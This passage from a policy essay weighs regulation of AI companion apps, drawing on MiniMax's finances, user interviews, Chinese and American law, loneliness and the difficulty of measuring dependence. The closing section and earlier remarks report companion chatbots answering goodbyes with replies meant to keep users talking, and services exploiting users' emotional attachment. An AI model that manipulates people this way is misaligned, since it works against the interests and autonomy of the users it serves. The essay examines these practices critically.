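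The incentive can also weaken when a company earns more from other businesses. MiniMax, the maker of Talkie, earned $117 million in the first half of 2026, and 63.4% of it came from business services, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). All its consumer products, including Talkie, brought in the remaining $43 million or so. China's rules had not yet taken effect, so they can't explain this revenue mix. In November Apple removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide over alleged sexual content, Caixin's *MiniMax聊天应用因“色情内容”遭苹果下架* (2026) reports. A company with other income can survive such a loss and has less need to exploit users' attachment, but it also has less need to protect attached users, as users of GPT-4o and Doubao found.

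### Neither prohibition nor deregulation

Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025. Most wanted rules, but not the ones they had encountered. One supported age limits but objected to giving a verification company her name and date of birth. Another, who works with teenagers, expected them to get around any age check. A third accepted intervention over suicide or child abuse, but not guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI".

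Safety measures had hurt some participants. One participant's messages triggered a switch to ChatGPT's safety system, which changed the chatbot's tone and displayed a badge. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the participant said. Another preferred the plain disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which did not change the conversation. Several participants described their own dependence clearly but kept using the chatbots. One said of relying on ChatGPT, "I am not blind. I see that I am." These interviews give reason to doubt that warnings and break reminders work.

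Eom and colleagues conclude that rules should cover continuity, the right to take data elsewhere, complaint handling and users' ability to challenge safety interventions. Most of these rules would make a company answerable to people who are already attached. The right to take data elsewhere would change the incentive most, for the same reason as China's right to copy chats. However, the study did not include people who gave up companions after serious harm, and they might well favour stricter rules.

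### Freedom, loneliness and the problem of measurement

Adults may reasonably object that a government should not decide whom or what they become attached to. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Fudan University comparison of the Chinese draft with the laws in New York and California, finds that American law largely accepts this objection. American law leaves the relationship to the user and intervenes mainly over suicide and self-harm, whereas Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their other relationships too. The objection is strongest against bans on companions and much weaker against rules on easy exits, accurate labels and data, because these rules let people keep a companion while making it easier to stop.

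Restrictions can also take comfort away from people who have little else. Song Wenxin, 22, told the Associated Press that AI had helped her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and had no friends her own age there. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, the columnist Phoebe Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should explore how to support people who seek such comfort. The experiments in which companions briefly relieved loneliness support this concern. If a rule closes a service and puts nothing in its place, lonely users lose that relief at once, while any benefit to their other relationships is uncertain and comes later.

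The hardest practical problem is recognising dependence. Two hours a day with a companion might be a harmless hobby for one person but replace friends for another. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise China's rules for using a single crude standard to identify vulnerable people. They want regulators to consider people's mental state as well, and companies to assess risks beforehand.

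That would be more accurate, but a company would have to examine what people confide to judge their mental state. Mistakes would still be common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, or 1,500 per million. Suppose software caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,200 attached users and nearly 10,000 others, who might then feel as stigmatised as the participant whose messages set off ChatGPT's safety system.

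Regulators could test products rather than diagnose individuals. They could send the same goodbyes to every companion app, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count how many replies try to keep the user talking. They could also require large companies to report how use and cancellations change when they make a chatbot warmer. China's safety assessments already have to cover how long people use a service, though not whether they would rather have stopped.
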